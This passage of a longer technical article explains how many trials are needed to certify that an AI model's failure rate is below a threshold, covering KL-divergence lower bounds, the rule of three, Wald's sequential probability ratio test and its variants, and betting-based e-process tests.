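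Keeping the variance in the lower bound repairs most of the damage. As long as p_u is at most one half, every rate between p_s and p_u has a variance no larger than that of p_u, so the integral gives

$$\mathrm{kl}(p_s, p_u) \ \ge\ \frac{\Delta^2}{2 p_u (1 - p_u)}$$

This is half the chi-square bound, so the two bounds together determine the divergence to within a factor of two. In the running example, they put the lower bound on the number of trials between 519 and about 1,040. *Phase Transitions in Bandits with Switching Constraints* (2019) uses such "localized" versions of Pinsker's inequality to get sharper limits on what bandit algorithms can achieve.

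The loose constant affects test planning through Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an observed failure rate can be from the true one. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) shows that applying Pinsker's inequality to a tighter KL-based bound gives exactly Hoeffding's inequality. A tester who plans with Hoeffding's inequality therefore ignores the variance and, when failures are rare, will plan far too many trials.

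For the same reason, knowing that the number of trials scales as 1/Δ² is little help in deciding how many to plan. Khosravi and Huo prove that the certification time of their method matches the lower bound in its dependence on the margin and the error probability, but the constants can differ widely. For a 5% limit, a 3% failure rate and error probabilities of 5%, their guarantee for a single threshold caps the expected time at about 40,000 released answers, more than 70 times the lower bound of about 540. The method may finish much sooner than its guarantee, but the matching rates do not show how much sooner.

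Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, find that estimating a program's reliability to within ε takes Θ(1/ε²) runs, where Θ means "up to a constant factor". They conclude that this is too many runs to be feasible at the precision a reliability threshold requires. The constant also matters, because it depends on the variance, which is 250 times smaller at a failure rate of 0.1% than at 50%. Their tool exploits this with a bound that adapts to the observed variance. But a rarer failure usually also calls for a smaller ε, and the reduction in runs from the lower variance then only partly offsets the additional runs needed for the extra precision.

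### When both rates shrink together

So far the two rates have moved closer together while staying near 1% or 2%. A regulator who worries about a more serious kind of failure is more likely to lower both. If p_s is always half of p_u, going from 1% against 2% to 0.5% against 1% halves the margin but raises the floor only from 850 to about 1,710 trials. The floor was 3,800 trials for the same half-point margin at 1.5% against 2%.

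The square law has not failed here. Halving both rates divides Δ² by four, but it also roughly halves the variance underneath, so the divergence only halves. For small rates with p_s = r × p_u, the divergence is approximately

$$\mathrm{kl}(r p_u,\ p_u) \approx p_u \,(1 - r + r \ln r)$$

With r = 0.5 the bracket is 0.153, and at errors of 5% the floor is about 17.3/p_u trials, or about 17,300 when p_u = 0.1%. When r is close to 1, the bracket is approximately (1 − r)²/2, so the square law still holds and halving the relative gap between the rates takes about four times the trials. Moving from r = 0.5 to r = 0.75 halves the gap and raises the floor to about 77/p_u.

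The number of trials needed grows as 1/p_u because the test depends on failures, which become rarer as p_u falls. When the unsafe rate is twice the safe one, each failure moves the score by ln 2, however small the two rates are. At the lower bound, a safe model produces about 8.5 failures on average whether p_u is 2% or 0.1%, but producing them takes 20 times as many trials at 0.1%.

When both rates fall tenfold, the same number of clean trials provides about a tenth as much evidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the same ratio of one half because, she writes, safety reports most commonly claim a 50% reduction in harm. She calculates that 520 clean trials provide 3.78 bits (2.62 nats) of evidence for a rate of 0.5% over 1%, 0.375 bits for 0.05% over 0.1%, and only 0.038 bits for 0.005% over 0.01%.

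### A safe model that never fails

The cheapest case is a safe rate of zero. The square formula is useless there if p is the safe rate, because it divides by a variance of zero. In the exact integral, the factor t − p_s becomes t and cancels the t underneath. The slope no longer starts at zero, and the result is

$$\mathrm{kl}(0,\ p_u) = -\ln(1 - p_u) \approx p_u$$

When the safe model never fails, the margin is p_u and the divergence is proportional to it. Such a model produces the same record every time, so a deterministic test either always certifies it or never does. The numerator is therefore ln(1/α), and the test needs about ln(1/α)/p_u trials without a failure.

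When α is 5%, ln(1/α) is ln 20, or about 2.996, which gives the "rule of three". After n trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. For example, 300 trials without a failure support a claim that the rate is below 1%, and 1,500 support a claim that it is below 0.2%. Kaur's exact figure for 1% is 299 trials. She credits the underlying result to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

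Some confidence bounds also depart from the square law. According to *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, KL-based bounds tighten at a rate of 1/n when the observed failure rate is close to zero, while Hoeffding's inequality tightens only at 1/√n. Halving the uncertainty then takes twice as many trials with KL-based bounds, compared with four times as many under Hoeffding's inequality.

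The rule of three needs few trials because it allows no failures, but this also means it often rejects safe models that occasionally fail. In the running example, it requires 149 trials without a failure. A model at the safe failure rate of 1% passes only 22% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, a model would have to fail less than about once in 2,900 trials. A tester can rely on the rule only when they expect a good model's failure rate to be practically zero.

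The table compares the three cases, with both errors at 5% in the first two rows and α at 5% in the last.

| How the two rates are set | Evidence per trial on a safe model | Effect of halving the margin | Minimum trials on a safe model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close together, around a rate p that stays the same | Δ²/(2p(1 − p)) | about 4 times the trials | 3,800 for 1.5% against 2%; 15,900 for 1.75% against 2% |
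| p_s always half of p_u | 0.153 × p_u | about twice the trials | 850 for 1% against 2%; 17,300 for 0.05% against 0.1% |
| p_s equal to zero | −ln(1 − p_u), or about p_u | about twice the trials | 149 for 0 against 2%; 2,995 for 0 against 0.1% |

If an unsafe model fails in 0.1% of trials, allowing a safe model to fail half as often raises the minimum number of trials nearly sixfold, from about 3,000 to 17,300.

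## The test that reaches the minimum

Wald's sequential probability ratio test, or SPRT, stops as soon as the log-likelihood ratio reaches an upper or lower limit. Its average number of trials is close to the minimum for both safe and unsafe models. In the running example, with both tolerated error rates at 5%, it averages about 870 trials on a safe model and about 735 on an unsafe one, compared with minimums of 850 and 677.

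### How the test runs

The tester follows four steps:

1. Before the first trial, choose the safe rate p_s, the unsafe rate p_u and the tolerated errors α and β.
2. Set the limit for certifying at ln((1 − β)/α) and the limit for rejecting at ln((1 − α)/β).
3. Start the score at zero. After each trial, add ln(p_u/p_s) for a failure, or subtract ln((1 − p_s)/(1 − p_u)) for a clean trial.
4. Certify the model if the score has fallen to minus the first limit, reject it if the score has risen to the second, and otherwise run another trial.

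With both errors at 5%, each limit is ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19, or 2.94 nats. A failure moves the total 0.693 nats toward the unsafe limit, and a clean trial moves it 0.0102 nats toward the safe limit. A model that never fails is therefore certified after 291 trials, and each failure adds about 68 clean trials to the number required.

Suppose a model first fails at trial 40. The 39 clean trials before it lower the score to −0.396, and the failure raises it to 0.297. The score then falls to −0.606 by trial 129, and a second failure at trial 130 raises it to 0.087. The score is now almost back at its starting value, because two failures in 130 trials, a rate of about 1.5%, don't favour either hypothesis by much. If the model has no more failures, the score reaches −2.949 at trial 429 and the test certifies the model. A third failure at trial 420 would delay certification to trial 498.

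Since there are only two step sizes, the tester can count failures instead of computing logarithms. The table gives the stopping points for the running example.

| Failures so far | Certify if the count is still this low at trial | Reject if the count gets this high by trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 291 | – |
| 1 | 360 | – |
| 2 | 429 | – |
| 3 | 498 | – |
| 4 | 568 | – |
| 5 | 637 | 56 |
| 6 | 706 | 125 |
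| 7 | 775 | 194 |

Setting different limits for the two error rates moves the two stopping thresholds separately. With α at 0.1% and β at 10%, the threshold for certifying a model rises to ln 900, or 6.80 nats, so a model needs 671 clean trials in a row. The threshold for rejecting falls to 2.30 nats, and four failures in the first 50 trials are enough to reject a model.

### Where Wald's limits come from

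The limits follow from the change of measure in the proof of the lower bound, which multiplies a record's probability by e^L. Suppose that every run ends exactly on a limit. All runs that end in a certificate then have the same score, and so do all runs that end in a rejection. With C for a certificate and R for a rejection, this gives

$$P_u(C) = P_s(C) \times \frac{\alpha}{1-\beta} \qquad\text{and}\qquad P_s(R) = P_u(R) \times \frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

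The test always ends in one verdict or the other, so P_s(C) = 1 − P_s(R) and P_u(R) = 1 − P_u(C). The only solution is P_u(C) = α and P_s(R) = β, which are the error rates the tester asked for.

This argument holds only if the test eventually stops. Wang proves that it stops with probability 1 at every failure rate, even one at which the score has no average drift. He also suggests capping the number of trials and reporting "inconclusive" if the test reaches the cap. If the tester withholds the certificate then, the cap cannot increase false certifications, but it can increase false rejections.

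The equations cover only models that fail at exactly p_s or p_u, but the guarantee must also hold for models with failure rates below p_s or above p_u. Wang extends it by giving two models the same random number between 0 and 1 on each trial. Each model fails if the number is below its failure rate. The model with the lower rate therefore fails only when the other one does, so its score is never higher. If the test rejects the better model, it rejects the worse one on the same trial or earlier. A model below p_s is therefore no more likely to be rejected than a model at p_s. By the same reasoning, a model above p_u is no more likely to be certified than a model at p_u.

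### Why the average length meets the floor

If every run ends exactly on a limit, a safe model ends with ln((1 − β)/α) nats of evidence for "safe" in a share 1 − β of runs, and with ln((1 − α)/β) nats against it in the remaining share β. The average is

$$E_s[-L_N] = (1-\beta)\ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha} - \beta \ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\beta} = \mathrm{kl}(1-\beta,\ \alpha)$$

This is the numerator of the floor. By Wald's identity, dividing it by kl(p_s, p_u) gives the expected number of trials, which therefore equals the floor. The same calculation works for an unsafe model.

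Most tests need more trials than the minimum because they give the same verdict to records with very different strengths of evidence. The proof accounts for this loss with Jensen's inequality, which becomes an equality when every run that ends in a certificate has the same final score. The SPRT nearly meets this condition because it stops as soon as the score reaches the limit.

### Overshoot

In practice the score moves in steps and usually ends slightly past the limit, by an amount called the overshoot. In the running example, the last trial before a certificate is always clean, so the overshoot there is at most 0.0102 nats, the equivalent of about three trials. The last trial before a rejection is always a failure, and the overshoot there averages about 0.24 nats for an unsafe model.

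The evidence beyond the limit makes rejections more reliable than the tester required. The SPRT in the running example rejects only about 4.0% of models at the safe rate, although the tester allowed 5%. An ideal test with the SPRT's actual error rates would need about 733 trials on an unsafe model. The lower rate of false rejection therefore accounts for all but a few of the roughly 60 trials by which the SPRT exceeds the minimum of 677.

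The test certifies about 5.03% of models at the unsafe rate, slightly more than the 5% allowed. This can happen because Wald's limits are approximations that ignore overshoot. In *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, Fischer and Ramdas (2024) explain that these limits still keep the false certification rate to at most α/(1 − β), the false rejection rate to at most β/(1 − α), and the sum of the two to at most α + β. When both tolerated errors are 5%, neither actual rate can exceed 5.3%, and at most one can be above 5%. Fischer and Ramdas note that software packages often use the approximate limits anyway.

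A regulator who needs a strict guarantee can set the limits at ln(1/α) and ln(1/β) instead. Fischer and Ramdas call this version Wald's conservative SPRT, and it keeps the two error rates within α and β whatever the overshoot. The guarantee requires few extra trials. In the running example, the limits rise from 2.94 to 3.00 nats, a perfect model needs 296 trials instead of 291, and a safe model needs about 20 more on average.

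Wang gets his guarantee by setting Wald's limits for half the tolerated error, which takes more trials. With a tolerance of 5%, the limit is ln 39, or 3.66 nats, and the test averages about 1,130 trials on a safe model. His proof would work equally well with ln 20. He then bounds the average length by allowing for an overshoot of one full step of the larger size at either limit. For a safe model in the running example, his bound is about 1,400 trials, mainly because it allows for an overshoot as large as a failure's step, although the test always certifies a model on a clean trial, whose step is smaller. The bound is still enough to prove that the SPRT is optimal in the limit. As the tolerated errors shrink, the evidence needed keeps growing while the overshoot never exceeds one step, so the ratio of the average length to the floor approaches 1.

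Overshoot matters much more when a single failure moves the score a long way. Suppose the safe rate is 0.1% and the unsafe rate is 5%. A failure then adds 3.91 nats, more than the limit of 2.94, so the test rejects any model that fails once in its first 20 trials. The test takes an average of about 25 trials on an unsafe model, compared with a minimum of 18. The actual false rejection rate is about 2.2%, less than half the rate the tester allowed.

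Fischer and Ramdas recover some of this loss with sequential boosting. A score that passes the limit gives the same verdict as one that lands exactly on it, so they count the final step only up to the limit. This leaves some of the allowed error unused, which they use to give extra weight to evidence from trials that could overshoot. In simulations of a one-sided test on bell-curve data, boosting shortened the test by 3.4% when the hypotheses were close together and by up to 11.8% when they were far apart. The gain was small for yes/no data drawn from a finite population, as in an election audit, because the original test overshot only slightly. For a safety test that certifies on clean trials, the potential gain at the certifying limit is even smaller.

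### What Wald and Wolfowitz proved

The floor and the SPRT's average length differ slightly because of overshoot, which leaves open whether some other test could do better. Wald and Wolfowitz ruled this out. Take any SPRT, and let α′ and β′ be its actual error probabilities at p_u and p_s. Let N′ be the length of any other test that falsely certifies with probability at most α′ and falsely rejects with probability at most β′. Then

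$$E_s[N'] \ge E_s[N] \qquad\text{and}\qquad E_u[N'] \ge E_u[N]$$

Both inequalities hold at once, which is surprising because one would expect that a test could finish sooner on safe models by taking longer on unsafe ones.

The standard proof starts by assigning a loss to each trial and to each wrong verdict. Suppose that a model is safe with probability w and otherwise unsafe, and call a rule optimal if it minimizes the expected total loss. The best decision at any point depends on the results so far only through the score, and the optimal rule is to continue while the score lies between two limits, so it is an SPRT. Conversely, for any SPRT and any w between 0 and 1, some choice of losses makes that SPRT optimal.

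If another test has error probabilities that are no larger, its expected penalty for errors is no larger either. If it also needed fewer trials on average, weighted by w, its expected total loss from errors and trials together would be below the minimum, which is impossible. This is true for every w. Letting w approach 1 gives the inequality for the average number of trials on safe models, and letting w approach 0 gives the one for unsafe models.

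The theorem applies to the error rates the SPRT actually has, which can differ from the ones the tester asked for. An SPRT with Wald's approximate limits is the shortest test for errors of about 5.03% and 4.0%, but not necessarily for 5% and 5%. A tester could use up the remaining tolerance for false rejection by moving the rejection limit slightly inwards. For yes/no trials with a cap on the length, a computer can calculate the exact error probabilities by tracking the probability of each failure count after each trial, and can then adjust the limits.

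The theorem applies only to models that fail at rate p_s or p_u, and other tests can be shorter on average for a model with a rate in between. It also concerns only the average number of trials, so a test with a slightly higher average may need far fewer trials in its longest run.

### Savings over a fixed number of trials

A test of fixed length has to run enough trials to separate the two rates even in fairly unlucky runs. Using the normal approximation, which treats the number of failures as following a bell curve, the required number is

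$$n = \left(\frac{z_\alpha \sqrt{p_u(1-p_u)} + z_\beta \sqrt{p_s(1-p_s)}}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

Here z is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normally distributed variable exceeds with the given probability, so z is 1.645 for 5%. The formula gives about 1,550 trials for the running example. An exact calculation gives about 1,570, with the model passing if it fails at most 22 of them. The SPRT's averages of 870 and 735 trials are 44% and 53% lower than 1,550.

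The saving grows as the tolerated errors shrink, and approaches a factor of four when the two rates are close. To see why, let both errors equal δ and let d be the average evidence per trial. For close rates, d is about Δ²/(2p(1 − p)) whether the model is safe or unsafe. The two step sizes differ by about Δ/(p(1 − p)), so the variance of one step is about Δ²/(p(1 − p)), or 2d.

After a fixed number n of trials, the evidence for the correct verdict averages nd, with a standard deviation of √(2nd). The test gives the wrong verdict if the evidence comes out negative. To keep the probability of this at δ, the average must lie z_δ standard deviations above zero:

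$$nd = z_\delta \sqrt{2nd} \qquad\text{so}\qquad nd = 2 z_\delta^2$$

The tail of a bell curve shrinks roughly like e^(−z²/2), so z_δ² is about 2 ln(1/δ) for very small δ. The fixed-length test therefore needs about 4 ln(1/δ) nats of evidence on average, while the SPRT stops at about ln(1/δ).

The table shows how the advantage grows, using the formulas for close rates and ignoring overshoot.

| Both errors | Evidence needed with a fixed length (nats) | Evidence needed by the SPRT (nats) | Ratio |
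|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.41 | 2.65 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 10.8 | 4.50 | 2.4 |
| 0.1% | 19.1 | 6.89 | 2.8 |
| One in a million | 45.2 | 13.8 | 3.3 |

The ratio approaches four so slowly that no practical test will reach it. For the error rates safety testers are likely to choose, the SPRT saves between half and two thirds of the trials. When the two models' failure rates are further apart, the limit also differs between safe and unsafe models. For failure rates of 1% and 2%, it is about 3.6 for the safe model and 4.5 for the unsafe one.

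### A claimed sixtyfold saving

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), a paper on certifying systems of several AI agents, reports a much larger saving in a background section that compares the SPRT with a fixed-length method. It works with reliability, which is one minus the failure rate, and calls each trial a session. For telling 85% reliability from 95% with an error of 5%, it gives roughly 58 sessions for the SPRT and 184 for a method based on Hoeffding's inequality. At an accuracy of 0.01, it gives about 300 and 18,445. That would be a saving of more than sixtyfold, far beyond the limit of about four for close rates.

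The figure of 58 sessions is correct, since the divergence kl(0.95, 0.85) is 0.0507 nats per session and Wald's limit is 2.94 nats. The lower bound with both error rates at 5% is 52 sessions.

The figure of 300 sessions is too low for telling 85% from 86%. The divergence between those rates is only 0.00040 nats per session, so the paper's formula, ln(1/α) divided by the divergence, gives about 7,500 sessions, and the floor is about 6,600. The 300 seems to come from dividing ln 20, which is 3.00, by 0.01, as if the divergence were equal to the margin. A divergence of 0.01 corresponds to a margin of almost five percentage points, so 300 sessions are about right for telling 85% from 89.8%.

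The paper describes the number of sessions the SPRT needs as growing with the inverse of the divergence, and the number the Hoeffding method needs as growing with 1/ε², where ε is the accuracy. The divergence shrinks with the square of the margin, so the SPRT's requirement also grows with an inverse square. Narrowing the margin from ten points to one raises the SPRT's minimum from 52 to about 6,600 sessions, a factor of 127. The factor exceeds 100 because the variance is larger near 85% than near 95%.

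Hoeffding's formula gives the number of sessions needed to estimate an unknown reliability to within ε in either direction, whatever its value, while the SPRT only decides between two given values. Estimating to within ten points isn't enough to make that decision, since a system with 85% reliability could produce an estimate of 94%. With a cut-off at 90%, the estimate would have to be accurate to within five points, and a one-sided Hoeffding bound requires about 600 sessions for that. Most of those sessions are unnecessary, because the bound doesn't take the variance into account.

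A fair comparison uses a fixed-length test that decides between the same two reliabilities with the same error rates. The table compares the published figures with those for such a test, calculated using the normal approximation, and with the SPRT's lower bound for the more reliable system. All the calculated figures use error rates of 5%.

| Reliabilities to tell apart | Published Hoeffding figure | Published SPRT figure | Fixed-length test for the same decision | Floor for the SPRT |
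|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% and 95% | 184 | 58 | about 90 | 52 |
| 85% and 86% | 18,445 | 300 | about 13,400 | about 6,600 |

The SPRT's advantage, measured against the floor, is a factor of 1.7 at a ten-point margin and 2.0 at a one-point margin. A developer who budgeted 300 sessions for the one-point margin would have less than a twentieth of the number the test needs on average.

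## When the true failure rate is unknown

The SPRT in the running example is the shortest test for models that fail at exactly 1% or exactly 2%. Real models have other failure rates, which the tester doesn't know. The table shows how the test's average length depends on the true rate, with both tolerated errors at 5% and overshoot included.

| True failure rate | Chance of a certificate | Average number of trials |
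|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | nearly 100% | 312 |
| 0.5% | nearly 100% | 444 |
| 1% | 96% | 870 |
| 1.25% | 79% | 1,220 |
| 1.4% | 59% | 1,330 |
| 1.5% | 43% | 1,310 |
| 2% | 5% | 735 |
| 3% | under 0.1% | 292 |

The test reaches a verdict quickly for models whose failure rates are far from the gap. It takes longest for models with a failure rate of about 1.4%, for which either verdict would be acceptable.

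When the true failure rate is 1.44%, failures raise the score as much as clean trials lower it, on average. The average step is therefore zero, and the score reaches a limit only by chance. Each step has a standard deviation of about 0.084 nats, and each limit is 2.94 nats away, or 35 standard deviations. A random walk without drift takes about the square of that number of steps to reach a limit, which is 1,230 trials. Overshoot adds about 100 more.

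In the worst case, the SPRT is still shorter on average than the fixed-length test, which takes about 1,570 trials, but the saving is only 15%. With stricter error limits, this saving disappears. If both error rates are 0.1%, the stopping thresholds are 6.91 nats from the starting point, and the SPRT averages about 6,800 trials at a true failure rate of 1.44%, even before counting overshoot. A fixed-length test with the same error rates takes about 5,500.

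### Making the worst case shorter

A test's average length depends on the model's true failure rate. The Kiefer-Weiss problem is to find the test that keeps the longest average length, over all failure rates, as short as possible while meeting the error limits at p_s and p_u. The SPRT doesn't solve it because its two stopping boundaries stay the same distance apart however long the test runs. If the evidence is still mixed after 2,000 trials, the model's failure rate is probably between p_s and p_u, and there is little point in waiting for a clear result.

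Gary Lorden's 2-SPRT comes close to solving the problem with a simple rule. The tester picks a rate inside the gap, here 1.44%, and runs two comparisons on the same trials:

- Certify the model once the results are 10 times as probable at 1.44% as at 2%.
- Reject it once they are 10 times as probable at 1.44% as at 1%.

The change of measure from the lower-bound proof also bounds the error rates. The test certifies a model with a 2% failure rate at most a tenth as often as one with a 1.44% failure rate, and it rejects a model with a 1% failure rate at most a tenth as often as the 1.44% model. It certifies the 1.44% model roughly half the time and rejects it roughly half the time, so both error rates are about 5% or less.

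The number of failures that leads to rejection rises by 1.21 for every 100 trials, while the largest number that still allows a certificate rises by 1.71. The two thresholds meet after about 2,640 trials, so the test always ends by then. Ignoring overshoot, the test takes an average of about 1,100 trials for a model with a 1.44% failure rate, compared with 1,230 for the SPRT.

The alternative to the SPRT needs more trials in the easy cases. It takes 407 trials to certify a model that never fails, while the SPRT takes 291. A tester who expects most models to be clearly good or clearly bad should therefore prefer the SPRT.

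### Choosing the easier verdict

Neither test estimates the failure rate. Garivier and Kaufmann study a test that does, for what they call overlapping hypotheses. Here, the hypotheses are that the failure rate is below p_u and that it is above p_s. Both are true if the rate lies between p_s and p_u, so the test may return either.

The test tracks the evidence for certifying the model and for rejecting it in parallel. After n trials with an observed failure rate p̂, the evidence for certifying is n × kl(p̂, p_u), because p_u is the nearest rate at which certifying would be wrong. The evidence for rejecting is n × kl(p̂, p_s). The test stops when either number passes a threshold. For example, if p_s is 1% and p_u is 2%, the test can usually certify a model with a true failure rate of 1.2% long before it could reject it, since 1.2% is much further from 2% than from 1%.

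Garivier and Kaufmann work out the number of trials for measurements that follow a bell curve with known variance σ². The gap runs from −ε to ε and the true mean is μ. As the tolerated error δ shrinks, the smallest possible average length approaches

$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{(|\mu| + \epsilon)^2} \ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

and their test attains it for every μ. The denominator contains the distance from μ to the farther edge of the gap, because the test can choose the verdict that is easier to prove. In the middle this distance is ε, and at an edge it is 2ε, so a model in the middle takes four times as many trials as one at an edge.

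The formula grows in proportion to ln(1/δ). In the middle of the gap, the SPRT's average length grows with the square of ln(1/δ), so it eventually needs more observations than a fixed-length test. A fixed-length test needs (z_δ σ/ε)² observations, and z_δ² approaches 2 ln(1/δ) as δ shrinks, so its length approaches the same formula with μ = 0. Stopping early therefore saves almost nothing for a model in the middle of the gap once the error limits are strict enough, and the fourfold saving from sequential testing applies only at the edges.

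Allowing for an unknown failure rate requires much more evidence at ordinary error rates. Garivier and Kaufmann's general threshold also covers yes/no data, and with δ at 5% it is 19 to 20 nats after a few thousand trials, compared with 2.94 nats for an SPRT between two fixed rates. Their test would need more than 6,000 trials to certify a model that fails 1% of the time.

### Tests that give only one verdict

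A regulator may only need to know when to certify a model, and can leave it uncertified for as long as testing continues. The test then doesn't need the second error limit.

In *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) use the reverse of such a test. A learning system chooses among machines that sometimes cause damage, and it uses an SPRT with a single limit to remove a machine once the evidence against it is strong enough. A safe machine has at most a small, chosen probability of ever being removed. Otherwise, its test runs forever.

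They give 1 + ln(1/error)/kl(p_u, p_s) as an upper bound on the average number of trials needed to condemn an unsafe machine. With an unsafe failure rate of 2%, a safe rate of 1% and an error of 5%, that is about 767 trials. The true average is higher, at about 827, because the bound includes only one extra trial for overshoot, which actually adds about 60.

For tests that only certify, Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, prove a very general lower bound. A power-one test is one that eventually certifies every safe model with probability 1. If the true failure rate is p, its average length satisfies

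$$E_p[N] \ \ge\ \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{\min_{t \ge p_u} \mathrm{kl}(p, t)}$$

A certificate rules out every unsafe failure rate t, so the proof from the two-rate case applies to each one. The test certifies the true model with probability 1 and a model at rate t with probability at most α, so the expected evidence against t must be at least ln(1/α). The test must meet this requirement for every t, so the rate that requires the most trials determines the minimum.

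The divergence kl(p, t) grows as t moves away from p, so the hardest unsafe rate to rule out is the nearest one, p_u. For a model that fails 1% of the time, ruling out a failure rate of 5% takes at least 121 trials on average, and ruling out 2% takes at least 960, which is far more than enough to rule out 5% as well. Requiring the test to rule out rates above p_u therefore doesn't raise the bound.

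| True failure rate | Minimum average trials to certify it as below 2% (α = 5%) |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 185 |
| 0.5% | 366 |
| 1% | 960 |
| 1.5% | 4,300 |
| 1.9% | 115,000 |
| 1.99% | 11.7 million |
| 2% | no finite number |

Here the relevant margin is the distance between the model's own failure rate and p_u, and it does not depend on the safe rate p_s. At a failure rate of 2%, the divergence is zero because the model is one of the unsafe models that the test must not certify. The test certifies it with probability at most 5%, and so runs forever at least 95% of the time. A model that fails 1.99% of the time is safe by definition, but its developer is in practice no better off.

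A test can also meet every error requirement and eventually certify every safe model, yet have an infinite average length. Agrawal and colleagues construct one by making the test ignore its data for a random period whose length is always finite but has an infinite average. Proving that a test will finish is therefore not enough to plan how many trials it will need.

### When the nearest unsafe case is out of sight

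The same rule applies when the unsafe alternatives differ in more than one number. Wang (2026), in *The Certification Exponent*, considers a team that wants to replace a deployed dialogue system with a new one, using only logs of the old system's conversations. Certifying that the new system is better takes at least ln(1/α)/K\* logged conversations, where K\* is the divergence from the true distribution of logs to the nearest one that could arise if the new system were no better.

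The logs may not show what happens when the new system takes actions that the old one rarely or never took. An environment where those actions turn out badly can then produce exactly the same logs as one where they turn out well. In that case K\* is zero, and no valid method can certify the new system with probability above α, even if the system is better and the logs are unlimited. Unlike a model at the threshold, which can't be certified because it is unsafe, a good system can't be certified here because the logs lack the relevant data.

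When K\* is positive and finite, Wang gives a method that attains the lower bound as α shrinks. In experiments on small decision problems, the method's median length was 1.13 to 1.64 times the bound. Simpler methods that reduce each conversation to a single score needed up to 4.1 times as many conversations as Wang's method, although a few were up to 18% faster on some small problems.

An extra assumption about the environment can raise the exponent from K\* to K\*\_F by excluding the nearest bad case. If the assumption is false, the error guarantee no longer holds, and Wang shows that the probability of a false certificate can rise to about α raised to the power K\*/K\*\_F. An assumption that halves the number of trials can therefore raise a 5% error probability to about 22%.

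### Building a certificate by betting

A tester can build a certify-only test for a failure rate as a series of bets. The bettor starts with one unit of money and bets before each trial that the model will not fail. The stake is λ, which may depend on earlier trials but not on the next one. If X is 1 for a failure and 0 for a clean trial, each trial multiplies the bettor's wealth by

$$1 - \lambda\,(X - p_u)$$

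A clean trial multiplies the wealth by 1 + λp_u, and a failure multiplies it by 1 − λ(1 − p_u). The wealth never becomes negative as long as λ lies between 0 and 1/(1 − p_u).

If a model has failure rate p, each trial multiplies the bettor's wealth by an average of 1 − λ(p − p_u). If the model is unsafe, p is at least p_u and the average factor is at most 1. Every bet is fair or unfavourable whatever the stake, so expected wealth is at most one unit at any stopping time. A running measure of evidence with this property is called an e-process.

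The tester certifies the model when wealth reaches 1/α, or 20 units at 5%. Ville's inequality states that an unsafe model ever reaches this level with probability at most α. To prove it, stop betting when wealth first reaches 1/α, or after m trials if it has not reached it by then. Expected wealth at that point is at most 1. Runs that reached the level hold at least 1/α units and all others hold at least zero, so

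$$1 \ \ge\ E[\text{wealth}] \ \ge\ \frac{1}{\alpha} \times P(\text{wealth reaches } 1/\alpha \text{ within } m \text{ trials})$$

Multiplying by α gives the result for m trials. The right side doesn't depend on m, so the result also holds for a test with no limit on its length. A tester can look at the wealth after every trial without raising the error rate.

With p_u = 2% and λ = 0.51, a failure halves the bettor's wealth and a clean trial multiplies it by 1.0102. These multipliers are the likelihood ratios of a 1% failure rate to a 2% failure rate, so the bettor's wealth is the exponential of the negative SPRT score. If the model never fails, wealth reaches 20 units after 296 trials, the same number Wald's conservative test needs.

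The stake doesn't affect the error guarantee, but it determines how fast wealth grows. The best stake for a model with failure rate p is (p_u − p)/(p_u(1 − p_u)), and wealth then grows by kl(p, p_u) nats per trial, which is the denominator of the lower bound. A bettor who doesn't know p may stake too little or too much. With the stake that is best for a 1% failure rate, a model with a 0.1% rate needs about 317 trials, compared with 185 with its own best stake. On a model with a 1.5% rate, the same stake is too large, and the bettor loses 0.0004 nats per trial on average. That model has about a 28% chance of never getting a certificate, even though it is safe by the certify-only definition.

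### What it costs not to know the margin

A simple remedy is to split the starting money among several bettors with different stakes. Suppose five bettors each start with a fifth of a unit, and their stakes are best for failure rates of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.25% and 1.5%. Their total is still an e-process, because a sum of unfavourable bets is unfavourable. The total must have reached 20 units by the time any one bettor has multiplied its share by 100.

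The evidence required therefore rises by at most ln 5, from 3.00 to 4.61 nats. A model with a 1% failure rate needs up to about 1,480 trials on average instead of 960, and one with a 1.5% failure rate needs up to about 6,600 instead of 4,300. This is a moderate increase for a test that works across the whole range. Agrawal and colleagues use a continuous version of this test, which spreads the money over infinitely many stakes.

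Five stakes aren't enough if the margin can be arbitrarily small. Agrawal and colleagues prove that, with α fixed, the average length must then sometimes grow at least in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{kl}(p, p_u)} \ln \ln \frac{1}{\mathrm{kl}(p, p_u)}$$

as the failure rate approaches p_u. The double logarithm is the cost of not knowing the margin. R. H. Farrell proved a bound of this kind in 1964 for standard families of distributions, and Agrawal and colleagues extend it to much more general data.

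The argument considers a series of safe models, each with a margin about a third of the one before. Suppose one test certifies all of them quickly. Because smaller margins take longer, the test has to issue their certificates on different time scales, such as around trial 1,000 for one model and around trial 10,000 for the next. A model exactly at p_u resembles each of these models on the corresponding time scale, so it has some chance of a certificate on every one of them. The change-of-measure argument puts each chance at no less than about

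$$\tfrac{1}{4}\, e^{-2\,E_p[N]\,\times\,\mathrm{kl}(p,\,p_u)}$$

The sum of these chances may not exceed α. If the expected evidence, E_p[N] × kl(p, p_u), were the same on every scale, each scale would add the same amount and the sum would eventually exceed α. The expected evidence must therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of scales. That number is roughly the logarithm of one over the smallest margin, which gives the double logarithm.

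The double logarithm grows so slowly that it hardly matters in practice. As the true failure rate goes from one percentage point below 2% to a hundredth of a point below it, 1/kl grows by a factor of about 12,000, but the double logarithm rises only from 1.75 to 2.72. A tester who only cares about margins above some minimum can avoid this growth entirely by using a finite set of stakes.

### Certifying a chatbot's released answers

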